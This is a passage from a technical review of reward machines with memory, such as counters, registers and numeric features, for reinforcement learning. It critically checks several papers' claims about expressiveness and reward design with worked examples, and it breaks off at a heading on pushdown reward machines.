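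The bonus for changing the term also needs care. Donnelly and colleagues describe it as an automated form of reward shaping (extra rewards that guide the agent towards the goal). In the sign task the term can change only a limited number of times, but in the parcel task every further A changes it. Suppose each step brings one event and γ is 0.95. An agent that collects parcels forever earns 10 per step, a discounted total of 200, while one that collects a single parcel and delivers it earns 10 + 0.95 × 110 = 114.5. The best policy is therefore never to deliver. With the paper's γ of 0.9, delivering is slightly better, earning 109 compared with 100.

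### What the experiments compared

Donnelly and colleagues tested the sign task with N from 1 to 10, using tabular Q-learning and 20 runs for each N. They compared their RML agent with two CRA agents, one trained with plain Q-learning and the other with counterfactual experience. For N up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than the plain CRA agent but slower than the one with counterfactual experience. For N above 3, only the RML agent learned the task.

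The failure is weak evidence about learning, because the researchers had built the CRA with rows for only the signs 1, 2 and 3, so it could not reward the task for any other number. They acknowledge this and call the limit arbitrary. Seven more rows would have covered every value in the experiment. The result does support the claim about convenience, since the RML specification needed no such list.

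The comparison of speed is weak too, because the rewards differed. The CRA gave 1 for each step of progress, −1 for failure and 0.1 for a new combination of states. The RML version, unlike the CRA, rewarded success ten times as much as a step of progress. All the agents used the same learning settings, which the researchers chose through initial testing.

A further experiment fixed N at 1 and trained agents for 1,000 episodes to test whether they need to see the monitor's state. The RML agents learned the task with or without the bonus for changing the term, but the RMLGym agent never learned it reliably, even with learning settings chosen by grid search. The bonus generally sped up learning, although the RML agent without it was slightly earlier to reach a policy that always succeeded. With N fixed at 1, the task is a regular one with four events, so this experiment shows the value of seeing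 the machine's state, not of stored numbers.

The paper also compares the size of specifications, measured in branches, for its conditional task. In this task, the agent sees A some number of times, then B. It must then go to C if it saw A fewer than M times and to D otherwise, where M is a constant. The paper concludes that the number of branches grows in proportion to M for reward machines and CRAs but stays constant for RML.

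The conclusion is wrong for CRAs. The argument is that a CRA can test only for zero, so it would need a separate state or counter for each value up to M. But it can count down from M instead:

| State | Label | Counter before the step | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | {A} | 0 | +(M − 1) | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | {A} | above 0 | −1 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | {A} | 0 | 0 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | {B} | above 0 | 0 | u₂ | 0 |
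| u₁ | {B} | 0 | 0 | u₃ | 0 |
| u₂ | {C} | any | 0 | end | 1 |
| u₃ | {D} | any | 0 | end | 1 |

With M = 3, two A's leave the counter at 1 and lead to C, while three leave it at 0 and lead to D. Four working states and one counter are enough for any M. RML would have an advantage if M arrived in an event, because the CRA would then need a row for each possible M.

The printed RML formula for this task also has its branches reversed. It sends the agent to C when n is above 2.5, but the task requires D in that case.

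### Guards over numbers, without memory

RML still needs a matching step that turns raw environment data into event types. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) aims to remove the labelling function altogether. Its symbolic reward machine has finitely many states, and its guards are linear arithmetic formulas over the numbers in the environment state. A guard can require that 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6. In each machine state, each possible input must satisfy the guard of exactly one transition.

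The guards can test numeric values, but the machine has no registers to store them. Suppose a warehouse robot's environment state includes its position and battery level. The machine can penalize the robot whenever its battery is below 20 using a single machine state with two loops, one for "battery < 20" with a reward of −1 and one for "battery ≥ 20" with a reward of 0. This works without registers because both guards depend only on the current environment state.

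Suppose a bell divides the robot's shift in two, and the robot earns a reward once it has made three more visits to the loading bay since the bell than it made before it. After two early visits, it earns the reward on the fifth later visit, and after seven, on the tenth. The robot's position and battery level can be the same in both cases when the bell rings. If the number of early visits is unlimited, the pigeonhole argument shows that no finite set of states is enough, whatever formulas the guards contain. One counter is enough if it goes up by 1 on each early visit, up by 2 at the bell, and down by 1 on each later visit until it reaches zero. The robot earns the reward when it makes a later visit with the counter already at zero.

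(Krug and Neider point out that Zhou and Li had already used the name "symbolic reward machine" for something else. Guards in that earlier version can refer to the whole history, so the limit does not apply to it.)

Krug and Neider give two learning algorithms. QSRM takes a finished machine from the designer, keeps one Q-table per machine state and learns from counterfactual experience. It converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. DQSRM, a version with neural networks, handles continuous environments but lacks this guarantee.

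LSRM also learns the machine:

1. It starts with a machine that has one state and trains an agent with it.
2. When the environment gives a reward that the machine did not predict, LSRM stores the episode as a counterexample.
3. It translates all the counterexamples into logical constraints on the transitions and rewards, and passes them to a constraint solver.
4. The solver looks for a machine with one state that fits every counterexample, then one with two states, and so on.
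5. Training restarts with the new machine and fresh Q-tables.

In one setting, the designer supplies the possible guards, while in the other, the designer supplies only a template, such as "x lies between two bounds", and the solver finds the bounds. Krug and Neider slightly overstate when they describe the template setting as needing nothing beyond the standard environment output, because someone still has to choose the template and, in their experiments, the number of formulas per state. They used boxes, which consist of one interval for each number in the environment state. A single box cannot express a condition such as x < y.

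The experiments tested the algorithms on two tasks in the office world, each of which requires visiting three places in order. One version of the office was a grid of 15 by 11 cells, and the other had continuous coordinates. The experiments also used Mountain Car, an environment in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, modified to have a hill on each side. The car had to climb the right-hand hill, return to the middle and nearly stop, then climb the left-hand one. At regular intervals during training, the current policy was run 20 times without exploration and its reward was compared with the maximum possible.

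Plain Q-learning did poorly, as did a DQN given the last 100 environment states. QSRM and QRM, the corresponding algorithm for ordinary reward machines, both reached the maximum on the grid. They performed identically, as Krug and Neider had expected, because replacing each formula with a label turns QSRM into QRM. Symbolic guards therefore save the designer from writing a labelling function but do not make learning faster.

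LSRM also reached the maximum on the grid and did well, though not optimally, in the continuous environments. For the office task that Krug and Neider examine in detail, the machines it learned on the grid gave the right reward on every episode that could occur. In the continuous office, the boxes in the machine it learned with templates missed the true boundaries by at most about 0.002, so the machine gave the wrong reward in some very thin strips. Agents trained with it still performed well. The paper proves that the learned machine becomes correct in the limit, but the proof assumes that the agent observes every sequence of environment states infinitely often, which is impossible when there is a continuum of sequences.

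### Conditions on all objects or any object

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) extends the guards differently, by adding the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". A guard in these first-order reward machines can refer to every object with some property or to any one of them. In the paper's running example, the agent must visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal.

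An ordinary reward machine needs a separate condition for each blue checkpoint and a separate state for each set of yellow checkpoints the agent has already visited. With ten yellow checkpoints, that makes 1,023 states, not counting the one where the agent has visited them all. The first-order machine needs one transition for "all yellow", one for "some blue" and one for the goal, and a designer can reuse it in a grid with a different number of checkpoints.

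A buffer replaces the missing states. It holds all the observations since the machine entered its current state, and entering a new state empties it. "All yellow" becomes true once every yellow checkpoint appears somewhere in the buffer, while "some blue" depends only on the latest observation. An agent still needs to know which yellow checkpoints are left, so learning has to account for memory that the short machine's states don't show.

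The machine cannot use the buffer to count, because repeated visits to the same checkpoint do not affect any guard. For a fixed, finite set of objects, an ordinary reward machine can always represent the same task with more states. The advantage of the buffer is a smaller machine, which also matters when learning the machine from experience. Ardon and colleagues report that their method learned first-order machines for tasks on which methods for learning ordinary machines failed. Krug and Neider object that first-order machines still depend on a labelling function, and that a condition on a numeric range needs a predicate with that range already fixed.

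### What arithmetic costs

Before training, a designer might want a program to check whether any sequence of events can earn the reward, and whether two versions of the machine always give the same rewards. Algorithms exist for both problems when the machine is a deterministic register automaton that only compares stored values. *Register automata with linear arithmetic* (Chen, Lengál and colleagues, 2017) lists both as PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton, though the running time may grow exponentially.

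Testing by hand is also manageable when only equality matters. There are infinitely many sequences of three values, but they fall into five patterns: all equal, all different, or one of the three pairs equal. One test per pattern covers every sequence. This doesn't work with arithmetic, because a guard such as n > 2 gives different results for b(2) and b(3).

A machine that can do arithmetic on its registers and use the results in guards can simulate a two-counter machine, and therefore any computer program. No algorithm can then answer the designer's questions for every such machine. This limit already applies to RML specifications with two numeric parameters that they can increase, decrease and test, and to CRAs with two counters. The monitor still runs without difficulty on any particular history, and a designer can still test all short histories if the values come from a small range.

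Chen and colleagues keep some of the arithmetic by dividing the registers into control variables and data variables. Guards can compare control variables, but these can only hold copies of input values or of each other. Data variables allow linear arithmetic but cannot appear in guards. A machine of this kind can add up a list or count how often its largest element occurs. For deterministic machines, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether two of them always give the same output, or whether one can ever give an output other than zero. Whether a machine can ever output exactly zero remains undecidable. Letting guards compare the order of two data variables, or even just read the last binary digit of one, is enough for the machines to simulate any program again.

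### Registers that compute the reward

Dohmen's doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado, *Regular Transformations In Sequential Optimization & Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses registers in the same way as these data variables. In its register reward machines, the label alone determines the next state. The registers change at every step, and the machine computes the reward from them. The reward can therefore depend on the whole history, but the machine cannot use a register to decide when a task is complete.

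The smallest example has one state and one register, with the update x := x + 1 and the reward x. Its rewards are 1, 2, 3, ... without limit, whereas a simple reward machine has only finitely many different rewards. Pairing the environment state with the machine state no longer makes the reward Markovian, because the reward also depends on x. Including x in the pair would give infinitely many states. Dohmen leaves open how to optimise such rewards in general.

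Unbounded rewards can also make the discounted return infinite. With γ = 0.9, the rewards 1, 2, 3, … have a discounted sum of 100, and Dohmen shows that the return stays finite for every γ below 1 if rewards grow polynomially. If the update is x := x + x, starting from 1, the rewards double at each step and the discounted sum is finite only for γ below 0.5. Squaring the register, starting from 2, gives 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, and no positive γ makes that discounted sum finite.

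Two of the thesis's general statements about growth are too strong. One is that a machine whose updates are all polynomials of degree two or more always produces this explosive growth, but squaring a register that starts at 1 leaves it at 1. The other is that register values in machines that only add grow either at most linearly or at least exponentially, but two registers that start at 0, with the updates x := x + y and y := y + 1, give x the values 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, …, which grow quadratically.

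Dohmen also considers the update x := dx + c, where d is between 0 and 1 and the label determines the new amount c. If d is always 0.9, an amount of 10 counts as 10 on the step it arrives, 9 on the next and 8.1 on the one after. The register holds a total in which older amounts count for less, which suits a reward based on assets that lose value over time. If the amounts are bounded and d is fixed below 1, the rewards are also bounded, so the discounted return is finite for every γ below 1.

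## Writing a reward with numeric features

The name "numeric reward machine" covers two designs by Levina and colleagues. In 2024, they put a distance d into the reward, so that the agent receives −d after each step. In 2025, they instead put a bounded variable into the transitions. This variable, such as the number of boxes left to collect, counts down towards a goal value. The machine receives one of three signals: the variable has decreased, it has reached its goal value, or neither.

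In both designs, the environment supplies the number at every step, so the machine does not have to count or store anything.

### Rewarding the agent for getting closer

The 2024 design is for tasks such as a-b-c, in which an agent on a grid must visit an object of type a, then one of type b, then one of type c. An ordinary Boolean reward machine for this task has one working state per object and gives a reward only at the end. On a large grid, an agent that starts by moving at random may wander for a long time before it receives any reward.

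Levina and colleagues propose two machines that give feedback earlier. Both have the same states as the Boolean machine and move to the next state when the agent reaches the current target.

The numeric-Boolean machine turns the distance into two propositions for each target, "distance decreased" and "distance is zero". It gives a small reward r > 0 for each step towards the target and a larger reward R for completing the task. The numeric machine uses the distance itself and gives −d. The rewards for a-b-c are as follows:

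| Step | Boolean | Numeric-Boolean | Numeric (−d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the current target | 0 | r | −d |
| No closer | 0 | 0 | −d |
| Reaches a or b | 0 | r | 0 |
| Reaches c | 1 | R | 0 |

Suppose the only target is an a three steps away, and the agent takes one step towards it, one step back, and then three steps to reach it. The distances after each step are 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The numeric-Boolean machine gives rewards of r, 0, r, r and R, and the −d machine gives −2, −3, −2, −1 and 0.

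An ordinary reward machine can express any reward that either of these machines can. A labelling function can report whether the distance decreased, like any other event, because that depends only on a single environment step. The −d reward depends only on where the agent ends up, so the full reward machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues can already give it. Levina and colleagues start from the simple version. Their claim that reward machines cannot handle inherently numeric tasks is therefore too strong, though their designs show how to use a distance.

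Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines are less suited to this kind of reward, although their guards test numbers directly. Each guard has a fixed reward, so giving −d would require a separate transition for every possible distance. The guards also test only the latest environment state, so they cannot directly check whether the distance has just decreased.

### How large the reward for progress can be

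If r is too large compared with R, the agent gets a higher return by walking back and forth than by finishing. Levina and colleagues work out how small r must be for the shortest path to have the highest return, assuming γ is below 1.

In their harder case, there are two targets of type a in opposite corners of the map, and the agent is between them. Reaching either one completes the task. Every move takes the agent closer to one of the targets, so every move before the last earns r. A path of T steps therefore has the return

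g(T) = r + γr + … + γᵀ⁻²r + γᵀ⁻¹R

Summing the geometric series and collecting terms gives

g(T) = r/(1 − γ) + γᵀ⁻¹ [ R − r/(1 − γ) ]

The first term is the same for every path. If the bracket is positive, the second term shrinks as T grows, so shorter paths are better. This requires

r < R(1 − γ)

The return from earning r forever is r/(1 − γ), so under this condition finishing must be worth more than wandering forever. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, r must be below 0.1.

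With only one target, a step away earns nothing and the step back earns r. An agent next to the target can finish immediately for R, or make one detour first for a return of γr + γ²R. Finishing is better if

r < R(1 − γ²)/γ

which is about 0.21 for the same R and γ. (The paper's printed formula gives R when the change in distance is zero, but it must mean that the distance itself is zero. As printed, the agent would earn R for walking into a wall.)

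The following table shows the returns for an agent one step from a target, with R = 1 and γ = 0.9:

| Detours before finishing | Two targets, r = 0.2 | One target, r = 0.2 | One target, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Two | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| Endless | 2 | 0.95 | 1.42 |

With two targets and r = 0.2, the agent steps away from the nearby target and back, and earns 0.2 each time. The first detour raises its return from 1 to 1.19, and every further detour raises it again. Levina and colleagues conclude that the path may not be the shortest if the condition fails, but a worse consequence is that the best policy is never to finish.

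The same r = 0.2 is safe with one target, so a designer who tests a reward only on a one-target map may not notice that it fails with two. The stricter condition is therefore better to use, but it becomes harder to meet as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the limits fall to 0.01 for two targets and about 0.02 for one.

Levina and colleagues call this dependence on the reward values problematic. For a single target, a designer could avoid it by penalizing each step away by r. An agent that took a detour would then lose r and later regain only γr.

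The −d machine has no such values to choose. Levina and colleagues prove that, for a single target, this machine always favours the shortest path over one with extra back-and-forth steps just before the end. For several targets of the same type, they propose using the distance to the nearest one and conjecture that the guarantee still holds.

The conjecture is easy to prove for a task that ends at the first target. The distance to the nearest target can fall by at most 1 per step. If it starts at D, it is at least D − t after t steps, and a shortest path achieves this minimum at every step. A longer path never has a smaller penalty than the shortest path at the same step, and it still incurs penalties after the shortest path has finished. The argument works for any γ, but only for tasks with a single stage.

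### The 2024 grid experiment

Levina and colleagues tested the machines on a grid of 41 by 41 cells with no obstacles except the outer walls. They measured distance as the number of horizontal and vertical steps. They generated 10 random maps with one object of each type and 10 with two of each. On every map the agent started from the same position and had to learn three tasks: a, a-b and a-b-c.

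The experiments used three learners: plain Q-learning on the product MDP, Q-learning with counterfactual experience, and a hierarchical learner with one policy for carrying out each machine transition and another for choosing which transition to attempt.

They combined all three with each of the two new machines. For the Boolean machine, they used only the hierarchical learner and counterfactual Q-learning with potential-based reward shaping, which does not change which policies are optimal. They ran each combination six times per map and measured the average reward per step, scaled so that 1 matched the best policy found by value iteration, a planning method.

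The Boolean machine gave a reward of 1 at the end. The numeric-Boolean machine used r = 0.1 and R = 1,000, which meet the stricter condition for any γ below 0.9999.

Methods with the Boolean machine learned more slowly than the others. Learners with the same kind of machine performed about the same on task a and differed only on the longer tasks. Counterfactual Q-learning was always at least as fast as plain Q-learning. With one object of each type, the numeric-Boolean machine did better than the −d machine, but with two of each, the −d machine did at least as well. Levina and colleagues therefore do not conclude that either is better.

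The speed comparison only partly reflects the difference between the machines, because the agents did not all have the same information. The distance rewards differ for steps towards and away from the target, and computing them requires knowing where the targets are. The Boolean machine's shaping rewards depended only on its states, so all steps that stayed in a given state earned the same shaping reward, whichever way the agent moved. A Boolean baseline with distance in its shaping rewards would have been a fairer comparison. The open grid also suits distance rewards, since every step that reduces the distance follows a shortest path. A wall between the agent and the target would change that, and Levina and colleagues leave obstacles to later work.

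They do explain one failure in detail. On the longer tasks with two objects of each type, the hierarchical learner settled on suboptimal policies with every machine. The paper describes a map with two main routes:

| Route | Steps to a | Steps to b | Steps to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| Bottom | 21 | 26 | 32 |

The hierarchical learner tries to complete the current transition as quickly as possible, so it goes to the top a. This saves one step at first but makes the whole route one step longer for a-b and eight steps longer for a-b-c.

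On the same map, the reward that the numeric-Boolean machine gives at intermediate targets affects which route is best. According to the paper's text, the agent receives R when its distance to a becomes zero, but the drawing in the workshop version by Levina and colleagues has r at a and b, and R only at c. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the machine for a-b gives 1,000 at both targets. The top route then returns about 200 and the bottom route about 193, so the agent should take the top route, which is longer but reaches a sooner. If the machine gives r at a instead, the shorter bottom route has the higher return.

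According to the paper, agents with the Boolean and numeric-Boolean machines found the shortest path in every task, but this can't be true of the hierarchical learner on the longer tasks. The numeric-Boolean methods also settled slightly below a score of 1 on task a with two objects of each type, and Levina and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Why the −d machine may have failed

The −d machine led to the shortest path only on task a. On a-b and a-b-c, the agents settled on non-optimal solutions and found a shortest path only after the researchers raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 for a-b and to 100,000 for a-b-c. The paper does not explain why the larger rewards were needed.

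The following calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests one explanation. Once the agent reaches a, the machine penalizes it for its distance to b. If b is far away, the agent may earn more reward by staying next to a and never reaching it.

Suppose the agent is one step from a, b is 20 steps beyond a, and γ is 0.9. The agent can hover by stepping away from a and back again, which gives −2, −1, −2, −1 and so on. The return is

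−(2 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ −15

If it steps onto a and walks to b instead, the rewards are 0 for reaching a, then −19, −18, and so on up to −1, and finally 0. The return is

−(0.9 × 19 + 0.9² × 18 + … + 0.9¹⁹ × 1) ≈ −101

Hovering gives a much higher return, even though it never completes the task. This is possible because discounting keeps the sum of endless small penalties finite.

A large enough final reward reverses the preference. The reward at b arrives 20 steps after the agent touches a, so it counts for 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its value. It has to be above roughly 700 to make finishing worthwhile, or above roughly 17,000 if b is 40 steps beyond a. This fits the finding that the agents needed very large final rewards, and a larger one for the longer task.

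The published map is a harder test for this explanation, because b is only 7 steps beyond the top a and 5 beyond the bottom one. For an agent next to one of the a's, the returns are:

| Position | Hover forever | Finish a-b |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the top a | −15.3 | −16.0 |
| Next to the bottom a | −15.3 | −8.1 |

On task a-b, hovering is therefore only slightly better at the top and clearly worse at the bottom. The case for hovering is stronger on a-b-c, where an agent next to the top a gets a return of about −40 if it finishes.

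The −d machine can also go wrong on this map because it penalizes distance to the nearest a, which makes the top a attractive from the start. If the two a's are in opposite directions, finishing a-b by the top route returns about −114 and by the bottom route about −122, although the bottom route is one step shorter. Even an agent that completes the task would therefore take the longer route. A final reward of 10,000 also corrects this, because arriving one step earlier makes that reward worth about 72 more.

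Both calculations depend on γ, which the 2024 paper does not state for its experiment. It uses 0.9 in its examples, and the group's 2025 paper uses 0.9 in its tabular Q-learning experiments. With γ = 0.99 and b 20 steps beyond a, hovering still has the higher return, about −150 compared with −177, but the margin is smaller. The 2024 paper doesn't describe what the agents did instead of taking the shortest path. Watching a few episodes of a trained agent would show whether it hovers next to a, takes a longer route or does something else.

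The numeric-Boolean machine avoids the problem because the rewards do not get worse when the agent reaches a. The agent earns r on arrival and r for each step towards b, the same reward it earned for each step towards a.

A designer who wants to keep a distance penalty can base it on the remaining length of the whole route instead of the distance to the next target. If b is 20 steps beyond a, the penalty before reaching a is d + 20, where d is the distance to a. The penalty is 20 at a and falls to 0 on the way to b. The remaining length can fall by at most 1 per step, so the earlier proof for a single target also covers this sequence, without any large final reward. However, the designer has to know the distances between the objects and, if there are several objects of each type, the best order of visits too.

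### A variable that counts down

The 2025 design uses numbers to describe how much of a task is left, rather than distances. It takes its signals from qualitative numeric planning, which tracks whether a quantity rises or falls without using its exact value.

A numeric reward machine of this kind has Boolean features, which are ordinary propositions, and numeric features. Each numeric feature belongs to a discrete variable w with a finite set of possible values, and the lowest of these is the goal. The transition function takes the current machine state, the truth values of the Boolean features and one signal for each numeric feature. In symbols,

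δᵤ: U × 2^P_Bool × 3^P_num → U ∪ F

where P_Bool and P_num are the sets of Boolean and numeric features. The rewards work as in an ordinary reward machine.

Levina and colleagues prove that the three signals cover every possible change, provided that w stays at its goal value once it gets there. With a goal of 0, the cases are:

| Previous w | Current w | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | decreased |
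| 1 | 0 | reached goal |
| 0 | 0 | reached goal |
| 2 | 2 | neither |
| 2 | 3 | neither |

The signals do not show the size of a change. A fall from 5 to 4 gives the same signal as a fall from 5 to 1, and the machine can't distinguish an increase from no change.

In the paper's main example, an agent on a grid has to deliver all the boxes to a station. It picks up a box automatically when it enters the box's cell, but it can carry only one at a time. The variable w is the number of boxes it has not yet picked up, and the Boolean feature s is true when it arrives at the station. The machine has two working states, whatever the number of boxes. Its transitions can take this form:

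| State | At the station? | Signal for w | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no box) | either | decreased or reached goal | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | either | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (carrying a box) | no | any | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | yes | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | yes | reached goal | end | 1 |

The agent cannot pick up a box while carrying another, so the signal "decreased" never occurs at the station in u₁. With two boxes, a successful run goes like this:

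| Event | w after the step | Signal | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks up a box | 1 | decreased | u₁ | 0 |
| arrives at the station | 1 | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| picks up a box | 0 | reached goal | u₁ | 0 |
| arrives at the station | 0 | reached goal | end | 1 |

The signal "reached goal" stays on after the agent picks up the last box, so when the agent returns to the station, the machine can detect whether this delivery is the last one. The signal serves the same purpose as the zero test in a CRA. However, a CRA keeps the count itself and needs only an event for each pickup, while the numeric machine needs something outside it to update w and report how it changes.

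The table works as a specification for any number of boxes, but the agent cannot learn from it directly. Because u₀ covers every search for a box, whichever boxes are left, the agent would keep overwriting what it had learned. Levina and colleagues first unfold the machine into a Boolean one, and most of the restrictions on the design come from this step.

They make five assumptions:

1. Every numeric variable is discrete and has a lower and an upper bound.
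2. The agent can observe whether each Boolean feature is true. (It must also be able to observe the signals for w.)
3. Each variable's values correspond to a finite collection of subtasks.
4. The agent can complete the subtasks in a collection in any order.
5. The agent can complete at most one subtask per variable in a single step, and completing one moves the machine to its next state.

A robot that can pick up two boxes at once breaks the fifth assumption. If w falls from 5 to 3, the machine receives only one "decreased" signal, so an unfolded machine that advances by one box is in the wrong state from then on. A continuous battery level breaks the first assumption, so a designer would have to round it to a fixed set of levels. If subtasks must follow a fixed order, the designer has to give each its own Boolean feature instead of grouping them under one variable.

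Levina and colleagues mention the distance to a goal as another quantity that a numeric variable could model. The distance can satisfy the general definition, but it does not fit the assumptions for unfolding, because the agent can move away from the goal again. If the distance goes from 3 to 2, back to 3 and then to 2, the signals are "decreased", "neither" and "decreased". An unfolded machine that counts down by one for each "decreased" signal would then be at 1, although the agent is two steps away.

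The 2025 paper also drops the rewards for progress. In its grid experiments, the agent receives 1 for completing the task and 0 at every other step. Levina and colleagues justify this by noting that positive intermediate rewards can lead to suboptimal policies.

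## Choosing a machine by what the task must count

A designer can now choose between finite states, counters, registers and numeric features, and a stack is one more option. Extra memory makes some tasks shorter to write, but it also gives the agent more configurations to learn about, so the designer should pick the weakest memory that fits the task. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Does the environment state already show the number? If so, the machine does not have to store it. A numeric feature is enough, or an ordinary reward machine whose rewards are functions of the environment step.
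2. Does the count have a small limit? If so, a finite machine can use one state per count.
3. Does the reward depend on a value that arrives with an event, from a range too large to list? If so, the machine needs registers.
4. Does the order of earlier events matter, and not only their number? If the agent has to undo things in reverse order, the machine needs a stack.
5. If only numbers matter, how many must the machine hold at the same time? It needs that many counters.

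Five tasks give five different answers:

| Task | What decides it | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 visits | The limit is 3 | Finite reward machine |
| A^N B^N | No limit, one count | CRA with one counter |
| A^N B^N C^N | No limit, two counts at once | CRA with two counters |
| Matched brackets of two kinds | The order of the opening brackets | Stack |
| "Repeat y times" | The event carries the number y | Registers with arithmetic |

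If the agent must finish a job while visiting a certain room at most three times, the finite machine needs a terminal state and one state for each visit count from 0 to 3.

In a task of the form A^N B^N C^N, the agent might collect N parcels, then weigh N, then deliver N. Each A raises the first counter, each B lowers it and raises the second, and each C lowers the second. On AABBCC the counters go through (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A machine with one stack cannot do this because it has to remove the A's from the stack to compare them with the B's, which leaves nothing to compare with the C's.

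Suppose a robot opens cupboards and drawers and must close them in reverse order. If ( and ) stand for opening and closing a cupboard, and [ and ] for opening and closing a drawer, then ( [ ] ) is right and ( [ ) ] is wrong. One counter for cupboards and another for drawers would end at zero in both cases, so the final counts don't distinguish them. If there are only cupboards, a single counter is enough.

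The task "repeat y times" needs a stored value only because y is given as a number. If a bell rings y times instead, a counter can record the rings.

### How two counters simulate a Turing machine

Bester and colleagues state that a CRA with two counters can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. If so, the last two questions would be unnecessary, and two counters would be enough for the brackets too. In *Real Time Counter Machines* (1967), Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg credit the underlying result to Minsky, who published it in 1961.

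The main idea is to store a stack as a number. Suppose the stack uses two symbols, represented by the digits 1 and 2 in base 3. A stack with 1 at the bottom and 2 on top becomes 1 × 3 + 2 = 5. Pushing another 1 turns 5 into 5 × 3 + 1 = 16. The machine cannot multiply directly, so it repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first counter and adds 3 to the second until the first reaches zero. After five of these moves the second counter holds 15, and one more move adds the 1. To pop a symbol, the machine divides by 3 in a similar way, and the remainder is the popped symbol.

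A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Two stacks can hold this tape, one for the part to the left of the current cell and one for the part to the right. Three counters can simulate the stacks, one for each stack and one for scratch work. Two counters are enough if one stores the three values a, b and c as the single number 2^a · 3^b · 5^c and the other does the scratch work. Adding 1 to b then means multiplying this number by 3, and b is zero if the number is not divisible by 3.

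The proof is correct, but it relies on a huge number of moves that read no event. With the base-3 code, a stack of 20 symbols is encoded as a number between 1.7 and 3.5 billion, and a push takes about that many moves. The CRA's definition permits these moves through the empty input ε, but the published learning algorithms never use them.

In the 2024 thesis, Bester gives three reasons for choosing counter machines: they are Turing-complete, they update once after each interaction with the environment, and their counters are simpler to implement than a stack or a tape. A machine cannot have both of the first two properties. The thesis takes its definition from Merrill's *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020), which is about machines that make exactly one move per input symbol. Bester adds the empty input to that definition, but under the thesis's rule for running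 the machine, it still reads a symbol on every move.

### What a machine can do with one move per event

In *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* (1968), Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg worked out what counter machines can recognise in real time, with one move per input symbol. A CRA in the published algorithms is a machine of this kind, with labels as its input symbols.

These machines can use one counter to track the number of open jobs when starting one job creates a fixed number of others. With one counter per dimension, they can check whether an agent moving on a grid has returned to its starting point. They can also recognize a^n b^n c^n d^n, an example from Merrill that no machine with a single stack can recognize.

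Machines for two tasks can also be combined into one. Fischer and colleagues prove that if counter machines can recognise two languages in real time, they can also recognise the strings in both, the strings in either, and the strings in neither. To build the combined machine, the designer runs the two machines side by side with separate counters. For A^N B^N C^N, one counter could check that there are as many A's as B's, and another that there are as many B's as C's.

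Restricting machines to zero tests also doesn't make them less powerful. Merrill proves that machines that can test whether a counter is at most 5, say, recognise the same languages as machines that can only test for zero. The simulation divides the counter's value by the threshold, then stores the quotient in the counter and the remainder in the machine's state.

The limits come from a counting argument. If a machine has q states and k counters, and changes each counter by at most 1 per event, it has at most q(m + 1)^k configurations after m events. With 10 states, two counters and 20 events, the maximum is 4,410. But if a robot opens a cupboard or a drawer at each of 20 events, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and each requires a different sequence of closings. At least two opening sequences must therefore leave the machine in the same configuration, and it will give the wrong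 reward after one of them. A machine with more states, more counters or larger changes still fails once m is large enough, because 2^m outgrows every polynomial in m.

Fischer and colleagues apply this argument to strings that consist of a word, a marker and the same word reversed. They show that a counter machine reading such a string from left to right needs exponentially many moves.

They also prove that each extra counter adds power in real time. Suppose a robot visits each of k rooms some number of times, and then a signal indicates one room to which the robot must return exactly as often as before. A machine with k counters can check this, but one with k − 1 cannot. A CRA without silent moves may therefore need more than two counters, regardless of what two counters can compute in theory.

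They also consider a task that repeats in rounds. In each round, an agent collects some parcels and then delivers at least one, but no more than it collected. Leftover parcels do not carry into the next round. A single round needs one counter, but when the next round begins, that counter still holds the leftovers, and the machine can only subtract a constant from it. Fischer and colleagues prove that no number of counters is enough for this task with one move per event, because some sequence of rounds will leave every counter holding leftovers.

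An instruction that sets a counter to zero in one move solves the problem with a single counter. Merrill's machines have this instruction, but the CRA's definition leaves it out, so a designer implementing a CRA should consider adding it. According to *Counter Machines and Distributed Automata* (2018), Petersen proved that a one-counter machine with a reset can do in real time exactly what one without a reset can do in linear time (moves proportional to the input's length). With two or more counters, linear time is strictly more powerful.

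The CRA also moves on an empty label, so it could use steps on which nothing happens to clear a counter or finish a calculation. But the agent decides how many of these steps there are, and it might have to learn to stand still until the machine has finished.

### Any language or any decidable language

Bester and colleagues claim that a CRA can model a reward function expressible in any formal language. No kind of machine can do that, since there are uncountably many languages and only countably many machines. Elsewhere they use a narrower class, the recursively enumerable languages. A language is in this class if some Turing machine accepts exactly the strings in it, though the machine may run forever on other strings.

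This is a problem because the learning algorithm needs the reward before it can make its next update. If the machine is still running after a million silent moves, it might accept on the next one or never stop. The program can't safely give a reward of 0, so training would hang.

In the thesis, Bester narrows the claim to decidable languages, for which some algorithm always stops with a yes or a no. This is the right class for rewards that a program has to compute, but it is still too large for a CRA that makes one transition per environment step. For example, a short program can check the robot's cupboards and drawers, so the task is decidable, but no CRA without silent moves can express it for every length.

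### Pushdown reward machines

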